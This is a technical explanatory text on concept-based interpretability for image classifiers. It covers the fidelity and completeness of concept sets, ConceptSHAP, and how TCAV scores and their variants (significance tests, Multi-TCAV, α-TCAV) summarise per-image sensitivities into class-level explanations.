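Suppose a second photograph in the earlier example has the activation (0, 2). An exact fit would need a negative amount of the first concept. The best permitted fit uses 0 of the first and 1.6 of the second, which gives (0.8, 1.6). The reconstruction error is (−0.8, 0.4), with a length of about 0.89. The true class score is −1, but the reconstructed score is 0, so the fidelity error is 1. The class weights have a length of about 1.12. Multiplying the two lengths before rounding gives a limit of 1, which the fidelity error reaches exactly.

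The error changes the score because it lies along the class weights. An error of the same length along (0.5, 1), which is perpendicular to the weights, would leave the score unchanged. This is why FACE can preserve predictions better than ICE despite a larger reconstruction error (0.50 against 0.30 for ResNet-34 on ImageNet).

Kůr and colleagues found that fidelity errors in a ResNet-50 were about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and a tenth of it after the last convolutional stage. The reconstruction errors mostly lay in directions with little effect on the output. At the convolutional stage, errors at different positions also partly cancelled when the network averaged them.

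A small fidelity error also means that the concept set is nearly complete, in that the concept amounts retain enough information to recover the prediction. The upper part of the network is one way to recover it, so the best possible way must do at least as well. In the ResNet-50 tests, newly trained heads reduced the error by at most about 9%.

Completeness of the attributions is a separate question, because it requires the individual contributions to add up. Kůr and colleagues split this error in two:

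attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The additivity error is the gap between the sum of the contributions, plus a baseline, and the *reconstructed* prediction. It is zero if the decoded head is affine. The decoded head is the whole calculation from concept amounts to class score, and affine means that it is a weighted sum plus a constant. Three common rules then give identical contributions, as the first photograph shows for the first concept:

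- Insertion adds the concept to an empty baseline: 3 − 0 = 3.
- Occlusion removes it from the full set: 3 − 0 = 3.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies its weight by its amount: 1 × 3 = 3.

ICE meets this condition at the last convolutional layer, so its contributions add up exactly to the reconstructed logit and differ from the true logit only by the fidelity error. For the second photograph, the contributions add up to exactly 0, but the network's score is −1. The exact sum is guaranteed only for logits, because softmax is not affine.

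### What breaks at earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the rest of the network is not affine, so the three rules can disagree. For example, if the class score is the product of the two amounts, both concepts are needed, and amounts of 3 and 2 give a score of 6.

| Rule | First concept | Second concept | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Gradient-times-input | 6 | 6 | 12 |

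Insertion gives neither concept any credit, because neither has an effect alone. Occlusion gives each the full credit, because removing either reduces the score to zero. The reconstruction is perfect here, so all the error comes from assuming that the concepts' contributions add up.

Kůr and colleagues also prove an upper bound on this error. For one photograph, the error is at most *M* times the sum of the squared amounts, where *M* is the greatest rate at which the gradient changes. In the example, *M* is 1, so the bound is 3² + 2² = 13, while the actual error is 6. The theorem applies only if the gradient changes smoothly, but the gradient jumps when a ReLU switches on or off. Most CNNs therefore strictly meet the condition only where no ReLU switches.

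The limit was also of little practical use in the tests, because it was hundreds of times larger than the actual attribution error. With 50 concepts just before the final layer, it was about 1,700, while the additivity errors were 2.4 for insertion, 4.5 for occlusion and 0.09 for gradient-times-input. In these tests, the non-linearity came only from the decoder, which turns concepts back into activations. The head was affine, so the tests don't show how well the rules would work at an earlier layer.

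The limit on fidelity also weakens. Multiplying each layer's limit can give *L* for several layers, but the product may be far too high. ICE's weights are also no longer constant, so Zhang and colleagues average them over many images.

### Sharing the credit: ConceptSHAP

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a way to divide credit when concepts interact. Each concept's share is the average amount it improves the result when the concepts are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the product example, each concept gains 0 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, so each receives 3, and the total is correct.

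Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, use this idea in ConceptSHAP. They divide up not one prediction but the completeness of the whole set, which they define as

completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

To get the accuracy from concepts alone, the method measures how close each part of an image is to each concept vector and discards the rest of the activations. A small trained network turns these measurements back into activations, which pass through the classifier's original upper layers. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, chance accuracy is 2% and the concepts alone reach 81.2%, completeness is (81.2 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 0.9.

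For a set *C* of *m* concepts, the score of concept *i* is

*sᵢ* = Σ [(*m* − |*S*| − 1)! |*S*|! / *m*!] × [η(*S* with *i*) − η(*S*)]

Here η is completeness, and the sum runs over every subset *S* of *C* that does not contain *i*. The factor in front is the fraction of orderings of *C* in which exactly the concepts in *S* come before *i*. The scores add up to the completeness of the whole set. Calculating completeness on one class's images gives scores for that class.

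The method can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, predicting the output from only one is no better than guessing. Completeness is 0 for either concept alone and 1 for both, so each scores 0.5. But two duplicate concepts, either of which is enough by itself, would also score 0.5 each, so the score does not show whether both concepts are necessary or one is redundant.

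Yeh and colleagues also search for concept vectors that make the set complete, while encouraging each vector to resemble actual image patches and to differ from the others. They tested this on artificial pictures in which five of 15 shapes determined the labels. From the patches closest to each vector, participants identified all five shapes, compared with three for ACE. For a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal, the search found 53 concepts, including a grass texture that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

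Calculating exact Shapley values for 53 concepts would require considering 2⁵³ sets, about nine quadrillion. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) notes that researchers therefore use approximations, which can slightly violate the rules that make Shapley values attractive. It also objects that ConceptSHAP, like ACE, neglects the structure of individual images. Kůr and colleagues also point out that Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy against the true labels. A concept set could therefore score well even if its predictions disagreed with the network's on many images.

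### Complete but hard to name

Completeness alone is easy to achieve. A layer's own channels reproduce its activations perfectly, but most of them have no name. A single vector along the class weights preserves one linear class score, but it shows only that the network gives the photograph a high zebra score. Counting whatever is left over as one more concept also guarantees completeness. Kůr and colleagues show that multi-dimensional concept discovery, which represents concepts as groups of directions, achieves exact completeness in this way. They stress that their own guarantees do not cover what the concepts mean.

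Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set is highly complete but its concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain. This is a useful warning, but we still can't learn from it what the network has learned.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* starts with names, pairing each concept vector with a phrase such as "pointy ears". It criticises ICE, CRAFT and FACE for highlighting coarse regions without naming them. However, its phrases may not cover everything the network uses.

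In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) encountered this trade-off with CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with written labels. They started with one vector per concept phrase and adjusted the vectors to reproduce CLIP's predictions. The concepts' contributions always add up to the concept-based score, but that score can differ from CLIP's own.

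On familiar ImageNet classes, a moderate weight on reproducing CLIP gave 69.9% accuracy and concepts that fitted the example pictures. A weight a hundred times larger matched CLIP's accuracy of 70.6%, but the explanations then included concepts unrelated to the picture.

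## How are scores for single images turned into an explanation of a class?

A global explanation usually condenses each concept's scores across many images of a class into a single number. Different ways of summarizing the same scores can rank the concepts differently.

### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known summary along with CAVs, in a method they called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images with positive conceptual sensitivity:

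TCAV score = number of images with *S*(*x*) > 0 / number of images

If 45 of 50 zebra photographs have positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means a small step towards the concept raises the zebra logit for almost every zebra photograph. A score near 0 means it almost never does, and one near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. A score of 0.9 does not mean that stripes supply 90% of the evidence.

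Kim and colleagues count the signs of the sensitivities because the result is easy to interpret for a whole class, though they note that a summary could also use the sizes. Schrouff and colleagues add that these sizes have no known scale. Photographs with large gradients could dominate an average, whereas counting signs weights every photograph equally. The drawback is that a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10.

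The official software differentiates the classification loss instead of the logit used in the published definition, according to the PyTorch Concepts documentation page *torch concepts.nn.functional.tcav score*. This loss is the negative logarithm of the class's probability, so the other classes also affect the result. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 50% probability of "zebra" and 50% of "horse", and a step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit at a rate of 2 and the horse logit at a rate of 3. The logit's sensitivity is 2, but the logarithm of the zebra probability changes at a rate of 2 − (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3) = −0.5. The software would therefore count the photograph against stripes, although the published definition would count it in their favour.

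### Other summaries of the same scores

The invented scores below are for five zebra photographs. In the fifth, tall grass hides most of the animal.

| Photograph | Sensitivity to "striped" | Sensitivity to "grass" | Contribution of "striped" | Contribution of "grass" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
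| 5 | −1 | 11 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Fraction positive** | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Mean** | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Grass has a higher TCAV score than stripes, 1.0 against 0.8, because it has a small positive effect in every photograph. Grass also has the higher mean sensitivity, but only because of the fifth photograph. Without it, the means would be 1 for grass and 2.75 for stripes.

Stripes rank first by mean contribution. Schrouff and colleagues summarise a class this way, averaging Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity over its images. These contributions are all changes in probability, so they are easier to average than raw sensitivities, but they still depend on the baseline.

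*Visual-TCAV* also averages contributions, using 200 images per class, but it selects the images according to the concept. For "striped" it uses any zebra pictures. For concepts that appear only sometimes, it uses only pictures that show them, such as church exteriors for "steeple" and interiors for "pews". The score therefore measures how much a concept contributes when it is present, regardless of how often it appears. If steeples appear in 40% of church pictures and contribute 0.3 when visible and nothing otherwise, their average contribution is 0.3 over the selected pictures and 0.12 over the whole class.

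Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) observe in *Summarize with Caution* that many software tools instead average the absolute values of local scores. They call such summaries makeshift because local methods are not designed to give a global view. Using absolute values stops positive and negative effects from cancelling out, but it also hides whether a concept counts for or against the class.

Another option is to rank the concepts within each photograph. "Striped" ranks above "grass" in four of the five, by both sensitivity and contribution. The length of the gradient does not affect a ranking by sensitivity. However, a ranking alone does not show whether the top concept had much effect. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) keeps both the ranks and the weights, and groups images with similar rankings instead of merging them all. This could separate the four photographs in the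 table dominated by stripes from the one dominated by grass. The method is meant for features with a fixed meaning, which would allow named concepts but not pixels.

Schnoor and colleagues keep the idea of voting but make each vote depend on how certain its sign is:

vote = Φ(*S*(*x*) / τ)

τ is the standard error in the sensitivity due to estimating the CAV, and Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the ratio into a number between 0 and 1. A sensitivity of zero gives a vote of 0.5. If τ were 2 for every sensitivity in the table, the average vote would be 0.79 for "striped" and 0.75 for "grass", which reverses the order of the TCAV scores. Under the method's statistical assumptions, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. The vote does not measure the size of the effect, since a tiny positive sensitivity gets a vote near 1 if the estimate is precise enough.

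Real scores also show the difference between counting and averaging. Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a software tutorial, reports both for 50 zebra photographs and GoogLeNet, an early CNN. In one layer, "striped" had a TCAV score of 1 with either of two random comparison sets, but its mean sensitivity was 2.2 with one set and 1.1 with the other. (The tutorial averages each gradient over five steps from a baseline.)

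### Testing a score against chance

Even a meaningless CAV gets a TCAV score, which can be high by chance. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a new set of random pictures. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores:

*t* = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

A value of *t* far from zero would be unlikely if the true mean were 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They count two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. An analyst who tests three concepts in nine layers has 27 hypotheses and should use about 0.002.

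The value 0.5 represents chance because a CAV trained on two random sets is as likely to point one way as the other. Swapping the sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, so the scores average 0.5 even if individual ones are far from it. The published code tests the concept's scores against those of random CAVs rather than against 0.5, as Schrouff and colleagues confirmed with the developers. The number of runs can also be much smaller in practice. The example in Kim and colleagues' official repository uses two, and Captum's tutorial compares "striped" with four random sets.

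With many runs, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. If 500 scores have a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.3, *t* is about 3 and the result is significant, although the concept raises the logit for barely more than half of the images. All the runs also share the same concept pictures, so the test cannot detect a bias in those pictures.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, checked the t-test on GoogLeNet by pairing textures with the class "great white shark" and colours with "apron", pairs that seemed unrelated. The test found a significant effect in every layer they examined. They attribute this to the scores of meaningless vectors varying more than the t-test assumes.

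Their alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept pictures, retrains the CAV, and counts how often the shuffled version scores at least as far from chance as the real one. They combined it with a new score, based on the change in probability after a sizeable step along the concept vector. The combination reduced false positives to 13% for textures and 5% for colours, and to zero after correcting for multiple tests. With the original TCAV score, the permutation test still gave 60% for textures before correction, so the new test accounts for only part of the improvement. Nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks, but a test that finds every effect significant can't show which concepts matter.

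Researchers usually report the average score over all runs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) recommends dividing the available random pictures among many runs of modest size. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs, whereas the variance of a single TCAV score often stops falling as its random set grows. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to train one CAV on all the pictures and make each image's vote graded instead of all-or-nothing. Under their assumptions, this can give the same expected score as averaging many runs, with no larger variance.

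### Comparing related concepts

Kim and colleagues often calculated TCAV scores with relative CAVs, which contrast related concepts. A relative TCAV score for "striped" against "dotted" is the fraction of zebra photographs for which moving away from dots and towards stripes raises the zebra logit.

A high relative score does not show that the concept supports the class. If the vector is a difference of means and *g* is the gradient, then

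*g* · (striped mean − dotted mean) = *g* · (striped mean − random mean) − *g* · (dotted mean − random mean)

If the two terms on the right are −1 and −3, the relative sensitivity is −1 − (−3) = 2. It is positive even though both textures lower the logit, because stripes lower it less.

### What the first tests found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For "dumbbell", the concept "arms" scored higher than the alternatives, which was consistent with an earlier finding that images generated to represent a dumbbell also contained an arm.

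Other results suggested social bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept defined by pictures of people of one race was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", although the networks' training data had no labels for race or gender. The race concept had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output, while stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers.

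In one GoogLeNet layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the significance test. In every layer that passed, "striped" ranked highest. Pfau and colleagues later repeated some of these experiments and found that every result passed the t-test, so it is unclear how well the test filtered out spurious results.

Summarizing the image scores differently can also change the conclusion about bias. For the class "basketball" in a newer network, Schrouff and colleagues found TCAV scores of 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender, but the mean contributions of both were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. A high TCAV score is therefore weak evidence that race or gender had a large effect, though the researchers caution that this result does not prove the network unbiased.

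### The caption experiment

To compare TCAV scores with an approximately known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. Each network's training set had a different noise level, the probability that a random word replaced the correct caption. A cab picture always carried the word "cab" at 0% noise, but had a 30% chance of carrying another word, such as "rabbit", at 30% noise.

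A network could therefore learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested each network on pictures without captions, where accuracy would stay high only if the network could rely on the picture. They made one CAV for each class from its pictures and another from its captions, with all the other pixels shuffled.

For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture and the picture concept had a high TCAV score at every noise level. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption. As noise made captions less reliable, the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score of the picture concept rose.

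The accuracy test is only approximate, because a network that uses both sources may still be accurate without one of them. *Visual-TCAV*'s later experiment with wrongly tagged pictures is stricter because it makes the two sources conflict. In that experiment, TCAV scores often failed to show which source mattered more.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could communicate the same information to people. They recruited 50 participants online and used maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad for the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise. Each participant did six tasks for one network, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, they saw four images with their saliency maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

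Participants answered correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings showed no significant difference or favoured the wrong concept. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led them to the correct answer, the other did not.

This is good evidence that people had trouble interpreting these maps correctly, but it does not show that people understand TCAV scores better, because the participants never saw any. Kim and colleagues calculated the TCAV scores themselves and compared them with the participants' interpretations of the maps.

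### What a class-level score adds

The effect found in a single photograph of a woman in an apron may be specific to that picture, so it cannot show whether a network generally associates aprons with women. Scores for many apron photographs can show how consistent the association is. Kim and colleagues point out that local explanations of two images in the same class can contradict each other. A class-level score can show which pattern is more common, though it does not resolve the contradiction.

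The scores for a class can also be used to judge individual images. For instance, in a zebra close-up tested by Schrouff and colleagues, "striped" contributed more than was typical of 100 zebra photographs. Kim and colleagues made small changes to a noise image and to a photograph of something other than a zebra, so that a network classified both as zebras with at least 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for such images had a different distribution from those for real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest that this difference could help flag manipulated images, though it may not be enough for a defence against them.

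## What goes wrong when per-image scores are averaged?

A class-level score can mislead in three ways even when it is calculated correctly. Counting signs discards the size of each effect, averaging lets opposite effects cancel, and averaging also preserves any error that all the images share. Every TCAV analysis has one such error, in the estimated concept vector, because it uses the same vector for every image.

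### Small effects can outvote large ones

Suppose that a concept has a sensitivity of +0.01 in 60 photographs of a class and −1 in the other 40. The TCAV score is 0.60, which looks like mild support for the class. The mean sensitivity is

(60 × 0.01 + 40 × (−1)) / 100 ≈ −0.39

On average, then, a step towards the concept lowers the logit. The two numbers are consistent because the first measures how often the concept helps and the second measures how much it helps or hurts. But a reader who sees only the first will probably draw the wrong conclusion.

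The mean is the sum of two products:

mean = share positive × average positive score + share negative × average negative score

Here the mean score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.394. Reporting the share of positive scores, the average positive score and the average negative score takes little more space than a TCAV score and prevents this misreading. This works best with contributions, because a sensitivity of −1 may only mean that the gradient is steep for that photograph.

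Another problem is that the TCAV score counts only sensitivities above zero. As Schnoor and colleagues point out, a concept with no effect on any image therefore scores 0. A concept that counts against the class in every image gets the same score.

### Opposite effects can cancel

If the sensitivity to a concept is +1 in half of the photographs and −1 in the other half, the TCAV score is 0.5 and the mean is 0. Both make the concept look neutral, although it strongly affects every prediction. For example, the concept "grass" might raise the "tent" logit for photographs of campsites and lower it for photographs taken inside a tent.

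It doesn't help to average the feature importance vectors first and project afterwards, because the order makes no difference:

mean of (*gᵢ* · *v*) = (mean of *gᵢ*) · *v*

Gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) average to (0, 0), which removes the first feature's contribution to the average score of every concept that depends on it. The standard deviation of the scores reveals the problem, because it is 1 in this example and 0 for a concept that has no effect on any image.

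Partial cancellation is harder to notice. A mean of 0.4 can come from a sensitivity of 0.4 in every photograph, or from +1 in 70% of them and −1 in 30%.

There is some evidence of how much averaging loses, but it comes from a language model rather than an image classifier. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) split the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small into 32,768 features. They trained small classifiers on these features to recognise positive and negative film reviews, and scored each feature with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. They switched off features one at a time in 100 sentences and measured how this changed the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

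For features that were active in a sentence, the table shows the rank correlation of these changes with the sentence's own scores and with scores averaged over many sentences.

| Classifier and quantity | Sentence's own scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear, direction of effect | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Non-linear, direction of effect | 0.09 | −0.44 |
| Linear, size of effect | 0.20 | 0.29 |
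| Non-linear, size of effect | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Averaged scores predicted direction less well than single-sentence scores, but they predicted size no worse. An earlier comparison favored single-sentence scores for size too, but it included features that were inactive in the sentence, and switching those off has no effect, however high their average scores. Even single-sentence scores predicted direction only weakly, perhaps partly because the SHAP scores were computed for the small classifiers, while the test measured the language model itself. It is unknown whether averaging concept scores for images makes them worse at predicting direction to the same extent.

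### Errors that every image shares

Averaging reduces errors that vary independently from image to image, but not an error that all the scores share. Suppose that every score is 0.3 below the true effect, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 25 images, the average is typically between 0.2 and 0.4 too low. With 2,500 images, it is typically between 0.29 and 0.31 too low.

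Saturation can cause an error that averaging doesn't remove. If it makes the gradient along "striped" 0 in every zebra photograph, the mean over a thousand photographs is also 0, even if the stripes account for most of the score. Measuring the concept's contribution from a baseline can correct this, but it has to be done for each image before averaging. Averaging also doesn't help if the "striped" vector actually represents grass, because it does so in every photograph.

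### One concept vector for every image

The concept vector comes from a limited sample of pictures, so it always contains some random error. Write the estimated vector as *v* + *e*, where *v* is the vector that unlimited samples would give and *e* is the error. The mean sensitivity is then

mean of *gᵢ* · (*v* + *e*) = *ḡ* · *v* + *ḡ* · *e*

where *ḡ* is the mean gradient. Adding photographs of zebras makes *ḡ* more precise but leaves *e* unchanged. If the error in the vector raises every sensitivity by 0.2, it raises the mean by 0.2 with ten photographs and with 10,000.

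The obvious remedy is to use more pictures to estimate the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau analysed this for CAVs made with logistic regression, keeping the concept pictures fixed and increasing the number *N* of random ones. Under mild conditions, the errors in the CAV follow a normal distribution for large *N*. The sensitivity of a photograph is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls in proportion to 1/*N*, just as the CAV's does:

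variance of *S*(*x*) ≈ *g*ᵀΣ*g* / *N*

Here *g* is the photograph's gradient and Σ describes how the errors in the CAV's entries vary together.

The TCAV score does not always improve in the same way, because it uses only the sign of each sensitivity. If a photograph's true sensitivity is zero, random error alone decides the sign, which is positive about half the time however small the error is. Wenkmann and Garreau call photographs with a true sensitivity at or near zero "borderline points".

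Borderline points can make the TCAV score unstable because they share a CAV, so their signs can change together. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs have clearly positive sensitivities, and the other 20 have a true sensitivity of zero and nearly identical gradients. The TCAV score is then 0.8 with about half of CAVs and 1.0 with the rest, a standard deviation of 0.1. If the 20 signs changed independently, the standard deviation would be only about 0.02. With 10,000 photographs in the same proportions, it would fall to about 0.002 if the signs were independent, but would still be 0.1 with a shared CAV.

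Sensitivities of exactly zero may be rare, but small ones behave the same way until *N* is very large. If a sensitivity estimated with one random picture has standard deviation σ, an estimate with *N* pictures has standard deviation σ/√*N*. Getting the sign right about 98% of the time then takes 400 pictures if the true sensitivity is 0.1σ, and 40,000 if it is 0.01σ.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested this with 10 to 300 random pictures per CAV. They used several image classifiers, including ResNet-50, as well as models for text, tables, and images with text. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/*N* in every setting, but the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same in most of them. They attribute this plateau largely to borderline points. That is plausible, but a class of photographs with small but nonzero sensitivities would produce the same plateau over this range.

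### Replacing the all-or-nothing vote

There are two ways to stabilise the score. Schnoor and colleagues call the usual averaging over several runs Multi-TCAV. It divides *N* example pictures into *s* sets and trains a CAV on each. Their own method, *α-TCAV*, trains one CAV on all the pictures and gives each photograph a smooth vote:

vote = Φ(α*S*(*x*))

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and the parameter α controls how steeply the vote rises from 0 to 1. As α grows, the vote approaches the ordinary TCAV vote, except that a sensitivity of exactly zero still counts as 0.5. As α shrinks to zero, every vote becomes 0.5 and the score carries no information.

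To compare the methods, Schnoor and colleagues model the estimated sensitivity of one photograph as a normal variable with mean μ, the true sensitivity, and variance σ²/*N*. Each CAV in Multi-TCAV learns from only *n* = *N*/*s* pictures, so its sensitivities have the larger variance σ²/*n*. The expected votes are therefore

ordinary TCAV: Φ(√*N* μ/σ)

Multi-TCAV: Φ(√*n* μ/σ)

Since *n* is smaller than *N*, Multi-TCAV gives a score closer to 0.5. Averaging more runs of the same size makes the score more stable but does not remove this bias, because every run relies on an equally noisy CAV.

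Schnoor and colleagues derive two values of α from this model. The first, α*, gives the same expected vote as Multi-TCAV:

α* = √*N* / (σ√(*s* − 1))

The second makes the vote the probability that the true sensitivity is positive:

α† = √*N* / σ

This interpretation assumes that all true sensitivities were equally plausible before the analysis. A researcher who tests hundreds of concepts and expects most to be irrelevant should be more sceptical of the vote.

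The table shows the model's predictions for one photograph with a true sensitivity of 0.1σ. Multi-TCAV uses five sets, so it trains each CAV on only 8, 32 or 80 pictures.

| Example pictures | Ordinary TCAV | Multi-TCAV and α* | α† |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 160 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With unlimited pictures, the ordinary TCAV vote would be 1. It is the closest to that value at every sample size, but it is also the least stable when the sign of the sensitivity is uncertain. When the true sensitivity is zero, all the methods have an expected vote of 0.5, and their variances are 0.25 for ordinary TCAV, 0.083 for α†, 0.05 for Multi-TCAV with five sets and 0.032 for α*. In this case, α* has about a third less variance than Multi-TCAV, whatever the number of sets.

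None of these four variances falls as *N* grows. Both α* and α† increase with √*N*, so the vote becomes steeper at the same rate as the sensitivity becomes more precise. With α†, the vote for a neutral concept is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a vote of 0.9 alone is weak evidence. Only a fixed α makes the vote for a neutral concept settle at 0.5 as pictures are added.

The model also helps decide whether to split a limited number of pictures among several runs (Multi-TCAV), as Wenkmann and Garreau recommend, or to train a single CAV on all of them. Splitting makes the score much more stable when the sign is in doubt. For the photograph in the table, with 40 pictures, the variance is 0.19 for ordinary TCAV and 0.05 for Multi-TCAV. With 400 pictures, the effect is clear, and splitting makes the score less stable (a variance of 0.030 instead of 0.022) and moves it closer to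 0.5. If the model holds, α* is at least as good as Multi-TCAV in both cases and needs only one CAV.

### Calibrating each photograph

A single α for the whole class would make the vote too steep for some photographs and too flat for others, because the same error in the CAV changes the score *S* more when the gradient is large. *α-TCAV* therefore calibrates the vote with each photograph's standard error, τ(*x*). The vote is Φ(*S*/τ) for the probability version and Φ(*S*/(τ√(*s* − 1))) for the version that matches Multi-TCAV.

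Suppose two photographs both have a sensitivity of 1, with standard errors of 0.5 and 2. The probability version gives votes of Φ(2) = 0.98 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69. The version that matches Multi-TCAV with five sets gives 0.84 and 0.60.

If the CAV is a difference of means, τ is easy to estimate without training any more CAVs. The researcher takes the dot product of the photograph's gradient with the activations of every example picture, then calculates

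τ² = variance among concept pictures / their number + variance among comparison pictures / their number

The first version of *α-TCAV* instead estimated σ from the spread of sensitivities across the photographs of a class. That treats real differences between photographs as noise. In the example with half the sensitivities at +1 and half at −1, σ would be large even if the CAV were perfect.

Schnoor and colleagues tested that first version, which used a slightly different smooth curve, on ResNet-50 with dotted, striped and zigzagged textures. They used 1,000 random pictures and repeated each setting 50 times. With sensitivities rescaled to a typical size of 1 and α fixed at 1, the variance was only 8–13% of Multi-TCAV's, but the scores moved closer to 0.5. Low variance alone doesn't make a method good, since a method that always returned 0.5 would have no variance. A single estimate took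 about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for Multi-TCAV with 50 CAVs.

In another test, they increased the total number of pictures. The variance of the smooth scores fell, while that of ordinary TCAV stayed flat. But they always trained the CAV for ordinary TCAV on 50 pictures, however many were available, so there was no reason to expect its variance to fall. The test therefore provides little evidence about borderline points.

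Smooth votes address the noise in the CAV and help with the other faults only by accident. If every standard error is 0.02 in the example of 60 photographs at +0.01 and 40 at −1, the probability version gives each of the 60 small sensitivities a vote of 0.69, and the class score is 0.41 instead of 0.60. If more pictures reduce the standard error to 0.001, those votes rise to nearly 1 and the score returns to 0.60.

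### Do separate analyses miss what a class has in common?

Wu and colleagues object to explaining images one at a time and then summarising the results. They argue that gradients rely on a linear approximation, which holds only close to each image or in the network's last layer. They also argue that analysing images separately ignores the connections among images of a class, so a summary may miss the general properties the network has learned.

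The argument about gradients concerns the scores that go into the average, and it applies just as much to a single image. To test the argument about separate analyses, suppose that every score is perfectly accurate. Let *h*(*aᵢ*) be the zebra score of photograph *i*, and *h*(*aᵢ*′) its score after someone has removed the stripes and nothing else. The mean contribution is

mean of [*h*(*aᵢ*) − *h*(*aᵢ*′)] = mean score with stripes − mean score without stripes

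This is exactly the average effect of removing stripes from the photographs in the class. Analyzing the photographs together could not make it more accurate, so analyzing each one separately and averaging the results is a valid way to measure an average effect.

But the average effect does not describe how the network decides. Imagine two networks and a set of zebra photographs, half of them close-ups and half distant views, all with visible stripes and manes:

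| Network | Close-ups | Distant views | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stripes 0.5, mane 0.5 | stripes 0.5, mane 0.5 | stripes 0.5, mane 0.5 |
| B | stripes 1, mane 0 | stripes 0, mane 1 | stripes 0.5, mane 0.5 |

The means are identical. If a photograph needs a score of at least 0.4 to count as a zebra, network A still recognises every zebra with its stripes removed, while network B fails on all the close-ups. Averaging the separate scores removes this difference.

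Some of a network's rules do not show up even in the individual image scores. Suppose a third network gives a score of 1 to any picture that shows stripes, a mane or both. Removing just one of these from a zebra photograph leaves the score at 1, so both contributions are 0 in every image, although removing both would reduce the score to 0. Comparing photographs would not fix this, because the problem comes from removing concepts one at a time. The two concepts have to be removed together from a single photograph. Testing only zebra photographs also doesn't reveal how the network treats a striped sofa, which it must reject to recognise zebras reliably.

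Wu and colleagues' objection is most convincing for concepts that matter a little in every image. A contribution of 0.3 in every photograph has the same mean as a contribution of 3 in a tenth of them, but only the first is common to the class. Their method looks for a single change that makes the network misclassify all of a class's images at once, which favours what the images share.

### Keeping different groups apart

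The simplest way to avoid cancellation and lost sizes is to show the distribution of scores. A histogram of stripe contributions would have one peak at 0.5 for network A and two peaks, at 0 and 1, for network B.

Separate histograms for each concept may still not show how the concepts combine. Another network might use both stripes and manes in close-ups, with contributions of 1 each, and neither in distant views. Its two histograms would match network B's, although network B never uses both concepts in the same photograph. To tell the networks apart, one has to treat each photograph's concept scores as one list and group photographs with similar lists. Network B's photographs would form the groups (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other network's would form (1, 1) and (0, 0).

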